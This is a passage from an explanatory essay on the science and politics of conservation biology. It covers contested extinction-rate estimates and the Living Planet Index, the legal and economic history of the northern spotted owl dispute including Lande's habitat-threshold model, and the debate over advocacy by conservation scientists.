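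Some skeptics made arithmetic errors too. The biologist John Briggs wrote that specialists had evaluated 25,260 species of butterflies, tiger beetles, dragonflies and damselflies and found only three extinct. Cowie and colleagues found that 25,260 was the number of known species. The IUCN had evaluated just 5,877, including four of the more than 2,300 tiger beetles. Dividing extinctions by all known species counts every unevaluated species as surviving.

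Dividing the number of extinct species by the number evaluated can instead overstate the share that has gone extinct. The IUCN had evaluated 24 of about 4,000 species in one family of diving beetles and listed six as extinct, one of which has since been found alive. Cowie and colleagues warn against concluding from this that a quarter of the family is extinct.

### Lomborg and the Danish committees

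The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg brought the skeptics' case to a much larger audience in *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001). He estimated that the world would lose about 0.7% of its species in 50 years, or 140 E/MSY. That is slightly more than the 100 E/MSY that Pimm and colleagues gave in 2014, and quite close to what many biologists now believe about recent extinctions. Lomborg disagreed with them about whether the rate would rise as more forest disappeared, and about how alarmed people should be.

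Myers complained that Lomborg got "a lot of mileage" out of the 1979 estimate while citing almost none of Myers's later work. That is fair as a criticism of Lomborg's scholarship, but campaigners had been repeating the old number for two decades. Spiked reports that Greenpeace removed an extinction claim from its website after Lomborg asked for scientific evidence.

In January 2002, *Scientific American* published four scientists' attacks on Lomborg's book. Lovejoy, who wrote the one on biodiversity, argued that Lomborg didn't understand how biologists establish extinctions. He credited Myers with being the first to say that the number of extinctions was large, at a time when better calculations were difficult. That is a reasonable defence of Myers as a pioneer, but it doesn't help a reader who had taken 40,000 for a measurement. Lovejoy also wasn't neutral, since he had made a similar forecast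 himself. The magazine printed Lomborg's reply in May.

Other critics complained to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty. In January 2003 the committees ruled that the book was scientifically dishonest by objective standards, but did not find Lomborg guilty of intent or gross negligence. In December the Danish science ministry overturned the ruling, largely because the committees hadn't documented his supposed errors, and in March 2004 the committees declined to reopen the case. The complaints gave Lomborg a grievance without settling the scientific argument, because the ministry faulted the committees' procedure and didn't vindicate his estimates.

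### One million threatened species

In 2019, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), through which governments commission reviews of the evidence, announced that around one million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. The figure of one million had been used before, but with a different meaning.

IPBES started from an estimate of 8.1 million animal and plant species, of which 5.5 million are insects. About 25% of the species in well-assessed groups are threatened, so the reviewers applied that share to the 2.6 million species that aren't insects. For insects they used a tentative 10%. The sum is

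$$0.25\times 2.6 + 0.10\times 5.5 = 1.2\ \text{million},$$

which they rounded down. If the share for insects were 5%, the total would be about 0.9 million, and if it were 20%, 1.75 million. Most of the million species have no name, and nobody has assessed them.

This calculation is much better than Myers's because its inputs are explicit and its rounding is cautious. But "threatened" covers a wide range of risk. A species with a 10% chance of extinction within a century can qualify for the lowest threatened category, so the estimate of a million threatened species is not a forecast of a million extinctions. A newspaper that reports it as one repeats the confusion over Wilson's doomed species.

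### The Living Planet Index

Most headlines about vanishing wildlife now come from the Living Planet Index, which measures changes in the size of vertebrate populations since 1970. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025) reports that WWF conceived the index in 1997 and first used it to communicate with the public. The Zoological Society of London now produces it. According to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), the latest edition tracks 35,803 populations of 5,790 species and shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

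The 73% figure is the average decline across wild animal populations, but many people take it to mean that 73% of wild animals have gone. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) illustrates the difference with two populations of black rhino. Between 1980 and 2017, Tanzania's fell from 3,795 to 160 and Botswana's rose from 30 to 50. Together they lost 95% of their animals, but the index uses the geometric mean of their ratios of final to initial size, which is $\sqrt{0.042\times 1.67}\approx 0.26$, a decline of 74%. The same method can make a severe decline in one population look widespread. If nine populations stay the same and one falls by 99%, the average decline is 37%. About half of the populations in the real index are stable or growing.

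WWF's *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations* (2024) correctly refers to average size, but it is easy to misread because a hurried reader will remember only "catastrophic" and "73%".

Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, argue that the index overstates population declines, partly because of counting errors. Suppose a population always has three animals, but one pair of surveys records a rise from three to five and another records a fall from three to one. Both errors are two animals, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so the index shows a 25% decline that never happened. Populations with only two counts are especially prone to this bias.

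The index also can't handle a population count of zero, because it multiplies yearly ratios. Its designers therefore add 1% of the population's average size to every count in any series that contains a zero, so a population that disappears is counted as falling roughly a hundredfold. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the overall decline in their version of the index shrank from 67% to 48%.

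The index's producers, McRae, Marconi and colleagues, replied in a preprint, *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. They point out that their software limits any yearly change to tenfold, and that the critics had switched this limit off. They also object that the critics' treatment of zeros and short series discards 79% of the land populations from the American tropics, where declines tend to be steep. The critics, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova, answer in their own preprint, *Reply to*, that better coverage doesn't justify using biased data, and that each of the index's main subjective choices makes the decline look worse.

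Those choices strongly affect the result. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, found a 20% decline between 1970 and 2012 when they weighted groups equally, but 58% when they gave more weight to groups and regions with more species. Our World in Data reports that dropping series shorter than ten years reduces the latest decline from 73% to 40%. Storch and colleagues concede that the true decline may be at least as steep as the published one, since biologists may never have surveyed the places that farmers cleared. The data show that many populations have collapsed, but they don't support treating 73% as a precise measure of change in vertebrate populations.

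### Is this a sixth mass extinction?

Biologists often define a mass extinction as the loss of at least 75% of species in a geologically short time, and most count five so far. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven, 2020) claimed that a sixth was under way. The paper called the acceleration of this extinction "certain" and said the extinction might be the most serious environmental threat to civilization.

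Cowie and colleagues base their estimate on land snails because most earlier studies relied on birds and mammals. Specialists judged that 10% to 17% of a random worldwide sample of 200 land snail species were probably extinct. Cowie and colleagues assume that other land and freshwater invertebrates have fared like land snails, that land and fresh water hold three quarters of all species, and that losses at sea are negligible. That gives 7.5% to 13% of about 2 million known species, or 150,000 to 260,000 extinctions, compared with 882 on the Red List.

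The first assumption is bold, as they acknowledge, because many land snails live on a single island or limestone outcrop, and a beetle with a wider range is harder to wipe out. When they divided the number of molluscs they knew to be extinct by the number of all known molluscs, they got only 16 E/MSY, but this calculation treats every species they hadn't examined as surviving.

Wiens and Saban challenged the "sixth mass extinction" label in 2025. According to The Spectator's *Is the 'sixth mass extinction' a myth?* (2025), Wiens accepted that Earth was on the brink of a major and catastrophic loss of diversity, but saw little evidence of a mass extinction. He and Saban also disputed a 2023 study by Ceballos and Ehrlich that counted lost genera of land vertebrates and their relatives. Wiens and Saban estimated that these animals make up only 2% of all species, according to Science News' *A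 sixth mass extinction?* They later found that extinctions slowed in many groups during the last century, which contradicts the claim that acceleration is certain, at least for the extinctions on record.

Ceballos and Ehrlich stood by their thesis, telling CNN that thousands of species had disappeared in the last century and that the trends affect all organisms, including microbes. Both claims go beyond the evidence, because the Red List has fewer than a thousand extinctions since 1500 and nobody has comparable records for microbes. Cowie and colleagues objected that Wiens and Saban had divided known extinctions by all described species, the practice they had criticized in Briggs. Wiens and Saban replied that August with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025). Cowie and colleagues had written in 2022 that the sixth mass extinction had not yet occurred, though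 they thought it had probably begun.

Much of the disagreement is about timescale. At Cowie and colleagues' rate of 150 to 260 E/MSY, it would take more than 5,000 years to lose 75% of species. Geologists would call that sudden, since the end-Permian extinction lasted about 60,000 years, but a voter who hears "mass extinction" probably imagines something much sooner. Cowie and colleagues cite research suggesting that the threshold could be only a few centuries away, but extinction would have to become much faster. *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* (Kaiho, 2022) sets the threshold at 60% and predicts that animal losses won't reach it. In its worst case, which includes nuclear war or continued pollution and deforestation, 20% to 50% of animal species die out, but nobody can test either forecast yet.

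The threshold for a mass extinction is also partly a convention. *Forty years later*, a review of the fossil evidence, finds that the five famous extinctions don't form a statistically distinct class. It concludes that the present rate of loss may be the second fastest in half a billion years, but the total number of species lost so far is still very small. A government could accept both findings and choose what to protect without deciding whether the present losses count as a mass extinction.

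### What the exaggeration cost

The clearest damage was to the field's reputation for accuracy. Simon attacked Myers's supposition in the 1980s, and Lomborg did the same in his 2001 chapter. Biologists with better evidence then had to defend, or explain away, a number they hadn't produced. Cowie and colleagues acknowledge that overdramatic headlines may fuel both scepticism and denial.

It is harder to show that the forecasts lost conservation any land, money or laws. Governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992, when the boldest forecasts were still circulating, and the alarm may have helped. Nobody knows what governments would have done if the forecasts had been more careful. WWF may have decided to rely less on alarm, since it subtitled its 2026 report "The Science of Hope" and highlighted recoveries such as the increase in wild tigers from about 3,200 in 2010 to roughly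 5,700 in 2025.

The exaggeration may also have made it harder to correct errors within the field. Cowie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people who deny or downplay the mass extinction "play into the hands" of those who advocate doing nothing. They may be right about the politics, but a young biologist who finds that extinctions have slowed could reasonably read that sentence as a warning not to publish. If enough biologists do, the published estimates will be too high even when every author is honest.

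## The northern spotted owl in science, court and Congress

Biologists who studied the northern spotted owl had to defend their figures in court, which those who forecast the loss of a million species seldom had to do. The owl evidence halted most timber sales in the federal forests of Washington and Oregon, and the government and the timber industry had years to look for mistakes in it.

The owl lives mainly in old conifer forests from northern California to Washington, where it nests in broken-topped trees and eats flying squirrels and woodrats that shelter in fallen logs. A nesting pair ranges over 3,000 to 5,000 acres (12 to 20 square kilometres), according to *Beyond the Spotted Owl Problem* (Flournoy 1993), a law professor's history of the dispute. By then loggers had cut an estimated 60% to 90% of the region's old growth. The federal Forest Service and Bureau of Land Management managed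 about 85% of what was left, so the owl's future depended largely on how much timber they sold.

### What the law required

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects species once the government has listed them as endangered or threatened. The Act's *Section 4. Determination of Endangered Species and Threatened Species*, published by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, requires officials to decide on a listing "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". "Commercial data" means figures on trade in a species. Congress used the word "solely" to keep the cost of protection out of the decision. The standard suits a crisis discipline, because officials have to act on the best evidence there is, even if it is poor. But it doesn't specify how likely extinction has to be before they list a species.

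Once a species is listed, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service and may not do anything likely to jeopardize the species. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress promptly amended the Act so that officials weigh costs when they designate critical habitat, the land a species needs, and a special committee can exempt a project altogether. In practice the Act rarely stopped a project. According to figures Flournoy cites, agencies held nearly 11,000 consultations in 1986. The Service found jeopardy in 52 of them, and only two projects failed to go ahead.

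The second legal basis was a Forest Service regulation under the National Forest Management Act of 1976. It required the agency to manage habitat to "maintain viable populations" of native vertebrates in each planning area, whether or not a species was on the federal list. The National Environmental Policy Act also required agencies to study the effects of logging before selling the timber, but they could still go ahead with the sale afterward.

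This mattered largely because people outside the government could enforce the law. The Endangered Species Act lets any citizen sue over certain violations, and American administrative law lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a judge to overturn it as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the agency had no reasonable basis for it. A judge applying that test checks whether the agency considered the evidence in front of it and gave reasons that fit, and doesn't have to work out how many owls there are.

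Environmental groups wanted to save the forest as well as the owl, but no law protected old growth as such. Flournoy describes the owl as a surrogate for the forest's wider value. Loggers could fairly complain that the lawsuits were about more than the owl, but the plaintiffs' motives did not affect whether the owl was in danger.

### Lande's model

In 1985 Andrew Stahl, who worked for environmental groups, showed the mathematical biologist Russell Lande the Forest Service's plan for protecting the owl and asked whether it would be enough. Lande answered with a model he published in 1988, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

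The model follows a young female owl. With probability $\varepsilon$ she inherits her mother's territory. Otherwise she has to find another, and she can search $m$ sites before she dies. A fraction $h$ of the land is suitable, and other owls already hold a fraction $p$ of the suitable sites. So a site is useless to her if it is unsuitable, which has probability $1-h$, or suitable but taken, which has probability $ph$. The chance that she never gets a territory is

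$$(1-\varepsilon)(ph+1-h)^m.$$

Let $R$ be the average number of daughters a female produces in her lifetime if she does find a territory. The population holds steady when each female replaces herself on average:

$$\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)(ph+1-h)^m\right]R=1.$$

Solving this for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-\frac{1-k}{h},$$

where $k$ combines the owl's breeding success, survival and searching ability into one number. It equals the share of sites that owls would occupy if all the land were suitable. If $h$ falls to $1-k$ or below, $p$ is zero and the owl dies out, even though some suitable forest is still standing. There is too little of it for enough young owls to find a home.

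Lande estimated that 38% of the forest in western Washington and Oregon was more than 200 years old in 1987, and used this for $h$. Fieldwork suggested that owls occupied about 44% of suitable sites. These figures imply that $k$ is about 0.79, so the owl needs at least 21% of the land to be suitable. The forest plans would have left between 7% and 16% suitable.

The 44% is an input to the calculation, so it can't count as a prediction that surveys confirmed. It also makes the threshold easier to understand. Rearranging the formula gives $h(1-p)=1-k$, where the left side is the share of land that is suitable but has no owls. In 1987 that was 56% of 38%, or about 21%. In the model, this empty share stays the same as loggers cut more forest, so the whole loss falls on the occupied share. Reducing suitable land from 38% to 30% removes about a fifth of the habitat but nearly half of the owls.

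The weakest assumption was that the owl population was already steady. Lande estimated its annual growth rate at 0.96, give or take 0.03, where 1 means a steady population. If the 0.03 is a standard error, the usual 95% range runs from about 0.90 to 1.02. Lande treated the population as steady because the estimate was not significantly below 1. That is a poor reason, since a test can easily miss a real decline (a type II error). At exactly 0.96, the population would halve in about 17 years.

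In this case, though, the mistake would have favoured the loggers. If owls were already declining, occupancy would have kept falling below 44%. If it had settled at 30%, the threshold would have been about 27% of the land, and the forest plans would have fallen even further short. A mistake in the other direction would have mattered more. If surveyors had overlooked many owls and the true occupancy was 60%, the threshold would have been about 15%, and the most generous plan would just have passed.

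Lande also argued that adding realistic difficulties, such as trouble finding a mate or a run of bad years, would lower $k$ and so raise the threshold. On the other hand, the owl depends more on a forest's structure than on its age, so some younger forest may also have been suitable.

Population viability analyses, which model a population's chance of survival, can be very sensitive to their assumptions. Patrick Foley's two models of the grizzly bears in Yellowstone gave expected times to extinction of 12,000 years and about 50 years. Lande's conclusion was less fragile than such a forecast because it depended only on which side of the threshold the plans were on, not on a date. Although an advocate had asked for the model, every assumption was in the equations, where the other side could challenge it.

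### From refusal to listing

Environmentalists petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service to list the owl, and in 1987 the Service refused, saying it had too little data. In November 1988 federal judge Thomas Zilly found the refusal arbitrary and capricious. He wrote that the Service had "disregarded all the expert opinion on population viability, including that of its own expert".

Zilly ordered the Service to explain why it thought the owl was not in danger of extinction, without ruling that it was. No expert on the record supported the Service's view. In April 1989 the Service reversed itself, and in June 1990 it listed the owl as threatened, a step below endangered. The case shows how the "best available" standard can work against delay. The Service was right that the data were thin, but they still outweighed its own position, which had no data behind it.

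The Service still declined to designate critical habitat, saying that it couldn't yet determine what the owl needed. Environmental groups sued again and won. In 1992 the Service designated 6.9 million acres.

### The Thomas report

Meanwhile the government had asked a committee of scientists for a "scientifically credible" plan to save the owl. Its chairman, Jack Ward Thomas, had never worked on owls, which made it harder to accuse him of bias. In 1990 the committee recommended setting aside 7.7 million acres, about 3 million of which would otherwise have been open to logging. According to Flournoy, the annual harvest would have fallen from the 3.85 billion board feet Congress had authorized to 2.6 billion.

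This was a compromise, and the committee expected the owl population to fall by 40% to 50% over a century before it stabilized. When members of Congress asked Thomas whether he could go lower, he reportedly answered that "we are already dooming up to half the owls".

Accepting that loss was a value judgement. The committee made it partly because it had been instructed to limit economic losses, and it was open about this. People who disliked the compromise could therefore object to it without denying the biology, and many did.

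The administration of George H. W. Bush disliked the report because of its cost. It reportedly asked government scientists to review the report in the hope of discrediting it, and it set up a cabinet-level task force to find a cheaper plan. The task force produced a three-page press release urging Congress to require a harvest of 3.5 billion board feet and to shield the timber sales from environmental laws. Flournoy writes that even people who found the report's recommendations unacceptable did not attack its credibility. She sympathizes with the environmentalists, but the task force's failure to rebut the report is good evidence for her view, since the administration had plenty of scientists and would surely have published a rebuttal if they had found one.

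Two years later, a team of specialists appointed by the interior secretary, Manuel Lujan, proposed protecting 7.5 million acres, which was projected to eliminate about 30,000 jobs. The same day, Lujan announced an alternative that would protect roughly half the area and eliminate half as many jobs. He acknowledged that under his plan the owl would have a 50% chance of dying out within a century. Lujan calculated as if owls and jobs both varied in proportion to acres. Lande's model suggests that this is wrong for owls, because halving the habitat can eliminate all of them.

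### Judge Dwyer's injunction and the riders in Congress

Listing the owl didn't by itself stop the Forest Service from selling timber. In a separate case, a coalition of environmental groups sued the agency under the viable-populations rule. In May 1991 the federal judge William Dwyer barred the agency from selling timber in owl habitat until it adopted a plan that would keep the owl population viable. Observers expected his order to delay about 80% of timber sales in the federal forests of Washington and Oregon for at least ten months.

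Much of the evidence came from the government's own staff. Eric Forsman, a Forest Service biologist and a leading authority on the owl, testified to considerable political pressure for plans that protected the owl as little as possible. He thought these plans had a very low chance of maintaining a viable population. A senior Forest Service official testified that two cabinet secretaries had deliberately ignored an instruction from Congress to revise the owl plan by September 1990. Dwyer concluded that the violations reflected a "deliberate and systematic refusal" to comply with the law and blamed higher authorities in the executive branch. The agency's specialists and the plaintiffs broadly agreed on the owl's biology, so he didn't need to choose between competing scientific views.

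Thousands of people in timber towns believed a judge had put one bird ahead of their jobs, and Forest Service employees began finding owls that someone had shot and nailed to signs.

Congress had been intervening on the loggers' side since 1987. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon and his allies attached provisions, known as riders, to annual spending bills. The first riders barred people from challenging forest plans for being out of date. This hindered challenges based on new research about owls, because that research was what had made the plans out of date. A later rider declared that timber sales following its guidelines satisfied the environmental laws at issue in two pending lawsuits. Supporters said that environmentalists would otherwise use new scientific findings to prolong the planning indefinitely.

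That complaint had some merit. New studies keep appearing in a crisis discipline, so a plan that has to wait for the latest one may never take effect. But the riders dealt with the problem by forbidding courts to hear the evidence, and during those years loggers kept cutting forest that would take centuries to replace.

The riders eventually failed for political reasons. An appeals court struck down the later one in 1990, and it had already expired when the Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 1992. By then the owl had become national news. Members of Congress from other states had usually deferred to their Northwestern colleagues on timber, but now some of their own voters cared about old forests. Hatfield could not get a new rider in 1991, and in August 1992 the Senate voted down another by 60 to 35.

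### The God Squad

One legal way around the Endangered Species Act remained, which was an exemption from a committee Congress had created in 1978, after protection of a small fish called the snail darter held up a dam in Tennessee. People call the committee the "God Squad" because it can allow a project that may wipe out a species. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Will Consider Timber Harvesting in Spotted Owl Habitat* reports that Lujan convened it in October 1991. The Bureau of Land Management wanted to sell 44 tracts of old growth in southwestern Oregon, totaling nearly 4,600 acres, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that logging them would jeopardize the owl. An exemption required votes from five of the committee's seven members.

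The committee had to weigh the economic benefits of the sales against those of the alternatives, so economists as well as biologists argued against each other at its hearings. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported on one economist, Whitelaw, who argued that forests gained value for the states that kept them. The chairwoman of a timber industry group called this "lunacy and fantasy economics".

In May 1992 the committee voted five to two to exempt 13 of the 44 tracts. But two injunctions still blocked the sales that July, according to BuildingGreen's *Logging and the Spotted Owl* (1992). The Fish and Wildlife Service and the Environmental Protection Agency had both opposed the Bureau at the hearings. Stahl, who by then worked for the environmentalists' law firm, said the agencies' evidence had strengthened his side's case in court.

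Environmental groups alleged that White House officials had talked privately with committee members about the exemption. In February 1993 the Ninth Circuit ruled that such secret contacts were illegal, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The court's order in *Portland Audubon Soc. v. Oregon Lands Coalition* (1993) required the committee to hold a hearing, with a specially appointed judge, to find out what contacts had taken place. The court itself did not find that anyone had put improper pressure on the committee.

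### Timber, jobs and owls after 1994

President Clinton held a conference on the dispute in Portland in April 1993, and his administration adopted the Northwest Forest Plan the following year. The plan took more than 11 million acres out of timber production, or 77% of the Forest Service and Bureau of Land Management land in the owl's range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lande's work contributed to the decision, and the plan protected 80% of the owl's remaining habitat. The Forest Service's original owl plan had protected 5%.

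*Labor Market Impacts of Land Protection* (Ferris and Frank, 2025) reports that between 1988 and 1996 the region's timber harvest fell by 87% in federal forests and by 38% overall. Much of the fall came before the plan took effect, so the injunctions probably caused more of it than the plan did.

The effect on jobs was harder to measure, because people were losing timber jobs for several reasons. OPB's *Timber Wars* (2020) includes a news report from about 1992 that 67 Oregon mills had closed since 1990 and more than 7,000 mill workers had lost their jobs. But there was a recession in the early 1990s, and private companies had already logged most of their old growth. Before the listing, the timber industry predicted the loss of nearly 130,000 timber and service jobs. The federal government forecast a loss of 13,000 in the near term and 28,000 in the long run.

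Ferris and Frank tried to isolate the effect of protecting the owl. They took the counties within 25 kilometres of its range, which had 114,600 timber jobs in the late 1980s, and compared changes in employment there with changes elsewhere between 1984 and 2000. Their estimate depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Fall in timber employment | Jobs lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other counties in the region | 14% | about 16,000 |
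| Counties across the United States | 28% | about 32,000 |

The regional comparison understates the damage if mills near the owl's range bought logs from federal forests and sold to firms farther away, because those firms suffered too. The national comparison overstates the damage if logging companies moved to other parts of the country and created jobs there. Ferris and Frank also compared the three owl states with Canada and found a relative fall of 23%, so a worldwide timber slump is unlikely to explain the losses. But this gap became large only after 1993, three years after the listing.

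The government's forecast was therefore about right, and the industry's was at least four times too high. The industry's forecast exceeded the total number of timber jobs in the affected counties, though it also included service jobs. Environmentalists who dismissed the losses were wrong too. Ferris and Frank found no sign that farming, mining, construction or conservation work absorbed many of the people who lost timber jobs, and only about 2% of working-age men left the region. The loggers who watched Kareiva testify had good reason to be afraid. Frank thinks the case marks roughly the upper limit of the losses a listing can cause, because it put 40% of an industry's resource base under protection.

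The owls also did badly. Ferris and Frank report that the population fell by 3.8% a year from 1985 to 2013, and at that rate only about a third of the owls would have been left. A 3.8% annual decline is a growth rate of 0.962, almost exactly what Lande had estimated when nobody could rule out a stable population. Some of the agreement is luck, because part of the later decline had a cause that his model left out. But anyone who read "not significantly different from 1" as good news in 1988 was mistaken.

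In 2020 the Fish and Wildlife Service found that the owl's condition justified moving it from threatened to endangered, but did not move it. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Service cut the owl's critical habitat by 3.4 million acres. The next administration paused the cut and then largely reversed it.

### Killing one owl to save another

Lande's model left out the threat from the barred owl, a larger and more aggressive relative from eastern North America. The barred owl spread west during the twentieth century, perhaps helped by trees that settlers planted on the Great Plains, and now competes with the spotted owl for food and territory.

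Lande's formula shows why this is dangerous. A territory held by a barred owl is no more use to a young spotted owl than a clearcut. If barred owls took half of the suitable sites, the share of land available to spotted owls would fall from 38% to 19%, below the threshold of 21%, even if no one cut down a tree. The forest plan could not protect spotted owls from barred owls, but without it the two species would have been competing for much less forest.

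Federal and university biologists tested whether killing barred owls would help spotted owls. In each of five study areas, they shot barred owls in one part and left them alone in another. The spotted owl population fell by about 0.2% a year where they removed barred owls and by about 12% a year where they didn't, a rate that would eliminate nearly three quarters of the birds in a decade. Because the experiment had a comparison group in the same forests, it produced far stronger evidence than conservation biologists usually have for a remedy.

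In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a strategy that allows trained shooters to kill more than 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. That is about 75 barred owls for every northern spotted owl, even using the 1991 count of about 3,000 spotted owl pairs.

Soulé would probably have accepted killing barred owls to save spotted owls, since he put the survival of a species ahead of the welfare of individual animals, and the barred owl is in no danger of extinction. Vucetich and colleagues raised an objection about cowbirds and warblers that also applies here. If people helped the barred owl to spread, it seems unfair to kill barred owls for having spread. Critics also doubt that the killing can ever end, because barred owls from the surrounding forests will move back in when the shooting stops. The experiments can't settle either objection, because they show only that removal works for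 as long as it continues.

Animal welfare groups challenged the strategy in court in late 2024. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel it.

### New rules for the forests

Fortune (2025) reported that the exemption committee was being discussed again in March 2025 as a way to increase logging. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the committee's criteria, told the magazine that the committee's analysis should also count how much standing trees are worth for protecting water supplies. A government that wants more timber would have to show that the logs are worth more than the standing trees, as the Bureau of Land Management had to in 1992.

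The second Trump administration has since weakened the Endangered Species Act's protection of habitat, and conservation groups are challenging the changes in federal court. But in July 2026 Oregon's Board of Forestry voted five to two for a plan that, together with an earlier one for endangered species, will restrict logging on about half of the western state forests. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon’s western state forests will see more conservation, less clear cutting* (2026) reports that officials must also keep some of the remaining land fit for spotted owls to move through. Officials expect logging to fall by about 20% over 70 years.

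Both of the members who voted against the plan work for the timber industry. They argued that the federal changes would expose Oregon to lawsuits. Environmentalists used lawsuits to stop the logging in 1991, and a timber company may now sue to restart it. The state could replace only a little of the federal protection, since its plan covers 640,000 acres, equal to about 6% of the area that the Northwest Forest Plan took out of timber production.

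## The arguments for and against advocacy by conservation scientists

Eric Forsman could testify about the spotted owl without saying whether the logging ought to stop. A Forest Service rule already required a viable population, so he only had to tell the judge whether the agency's plans would produce one. Often no law sets the goal, so a biologist who wants a forest to survive has to decide how far to go in arguing for it. The debate over advocacy by scientists is older than conservation biology. Nelson and Vucetich (2009), in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, quote the zoologist William Hornaday, who complained in 1914 that 90% of American zoologists stuck to their desks and did nothing to defend wildlife.

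### From explaining a finding to campaigning for a bill

Brussard and Tull (2007), in *Conservation Biology and Four Types of Advocacy*, sort advocacy by what it promotes. Professional advocacy means informing officials and the public about issues in one's own area of expertise. Scientists can also advocate for science, by explaining how it works and objecting when officials ignore it, for ecosystem services, such as bats eating pests on cotton farms, and for the natural world, mostly by getting children outdoors. Taking children outdoors is uncontroversial, so the dispute is mainly about professional advocacy, which includes everything from handing an official a journal article to lobbying for a law.

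The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. sorted scientists by how they treat a decision-maker's choices. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he described four roles. A pure scientist publishes results and leaves others to find a use for them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An honest broker sets out the range of options, and an issue advocate argues for one of them. Suppose a dam is blocking a river where salmon breed. A biologist could do any of the following:

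| What she does | What she might say | Pielke's role |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a finding | "The salmon are declining by 5% a year." | Pure scientist |
| Answers a question | "Yes, removing the dam would probably reverse the decline." | Science arbiter |
| Compares the options | "Here is what removing the dam, adding a fish ladder or doing nothing would do." | Honest broker |
| Recommends a means to a goal | "If you want the salmon back, remove the dam." | Close to issue advocate |
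| Recommends a policy | "You should remove the dam." | Issue advocate |
| Campaigns | "Ask your senator to vote for the bill to remove the dam." | Issue advocate |

People who argue about "advocacy" often have different rows in mind. Nelson and Vucetich count assessing a policy as advocacy, so for them it begins around the third row. Noss wrote in *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology* (2007) that "whenever we recommend, we advocate", which puts the start at the fourth row.

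Noss thought scientists should usually go as far as the fourth row and recommend an option. Scientists who only compare the options are assuming that officials understand the science and will act honestly in the public interest, and he believed neither. A recommendation makes it easier for the public to notice when an official ignores the scientists. It is also still a claim about cause and effect. Someone who would rather have the dam's electricity can accept that removing the dam would bring back the salmon, and still choose to keep it. The scientist adds her own preference only if she also chose the goal.

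### Healthy swamps and degraded forests

Robert Lackey, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, made the best-known case against advocacy. Lackey (2007), in *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy*, agreed that scientists ought to help with policy, especially when the public pays for their work. He objected to what he called normative science, which someone develops, presents or interprets with an assumed and usually unstated preference for a policy. He called using it "stealth policy advocacy", even when the scientist doesn't realize she is doing it. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

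1. Science can predict what each policy will do but can't show which one to choose.
2. Words such as "healthy" and "degraded" imply that one state of an ecosystem is better than another.
3. Officials and the public take these words for findings.
4. So scientists who use them pass off a preference as a finding.

The first premise is right, and Soulé would have accepted it, since he said that nobody could prove his normative postulates. Lackey listed preferences that he often found hidden in ecological papers, including that natural evolution is good and that more diversity is better than less, which are close to Soulé's postulates. Lackey called them valid preferences but denied that science requires anyone to hold them.

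The second premise is true of some sentences but not others. Lackey pointed out that a clearcut is degraded habitat for spotted owls and improved habitat for black-tailed deer. "Degraded for spotted owls" is a factual claim that a logger could check, so naming the species removes most of the problem. Lackey preferred words such as "change", "increase" and "decrease", and asked why anyone would define "degraded" carefully and then use it, unless to suggest that one condition is preferable. One reason is that an official who reads only that logging "changed" the owl's habitat doesn't know whether it got better or worse for the owl.

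Neutral words also don't guarantee a neutral measurement. Lackey thought scientists shouldn't leave introduced species out of a count of biodiversity, because doing so was a policy choice. But including them is a choice too. Suppose a lake with ten native fish species loses three of them and gains five introduced ones. The total rises from 10 to 12, while the number of native species falls from 10 to 7. A biologist who reports only one of these figures helps one side, whatever words she uses, so she should report both.

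Lackey supported the third premise with his own experience. The premise is most plausible for the word "healthy", because everyone wants to be healthy and few people ask what the word means for a lake. He noted that people can call either a malarial swamp or the rice paddy that replaces it healthy, depending on what they value.

Chan (2008), in *Value and Advocacy in Conservation Biology*, read Lackey as asking the field to give up its commitment to the inherent value of biodiversity. That reading is only partly fair. Lackey objected to scientific societies that declare diversity good, but he asked individual scientists to keep their preferences out of their findings, which they can do without giving up those preferences.

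### Who pays when a scientist campaigns

Lackey also doubted that science could stay credible for long once policy preferences had become established in it. Part of the worry is that a biologist who campaigns may save her forest but leave every biologist who testifies after her less trusted. If so, scientists will campaign more than is good for them as a group. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists and heard similar fears that advocacy could compromise their science.

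Nelson and Vucetich respond separately to the claim that advocacy always damages a scientist's credibility and the claim that it might. E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco all advocated and kept their colleagues' respect, which disproves the first claim. Nelson and Vucetich answer the second by arguing that only other scientists are trained to judge scientific credibility, and that scientists almost always consider honest work credible.

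This reply doesn't address the people Lackey was worried about, such as legislators. A legislator can't check a population model, so he has to decide whether to trust the scientist who built it. Her colleagues' respect for her may not reassure him if he thinks they all want the same thing. Nelson and Vucetich cite surveys in which much of the public wanted scientists to work closely with managers, but working with managers is closer to answering questions than to campaigning. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether campaigning makes people trust scientists less.

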